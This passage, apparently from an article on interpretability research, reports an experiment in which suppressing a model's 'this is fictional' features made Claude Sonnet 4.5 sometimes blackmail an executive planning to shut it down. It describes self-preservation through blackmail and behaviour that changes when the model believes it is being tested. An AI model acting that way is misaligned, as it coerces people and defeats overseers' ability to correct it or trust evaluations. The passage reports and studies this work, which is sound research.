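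Like the pattern for the invented dessert brand, "manipulation" might represent a topic rather than a purpose. Intervening on the model provides more information, though the results can be hard to interpret. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. Its belief that the scene was staged had evidently influenced what it did. This doesn't establish that the model had wanted to blackmail anyone all along, because the edit changed how it understood the situation, and it may have formed the aim only then.
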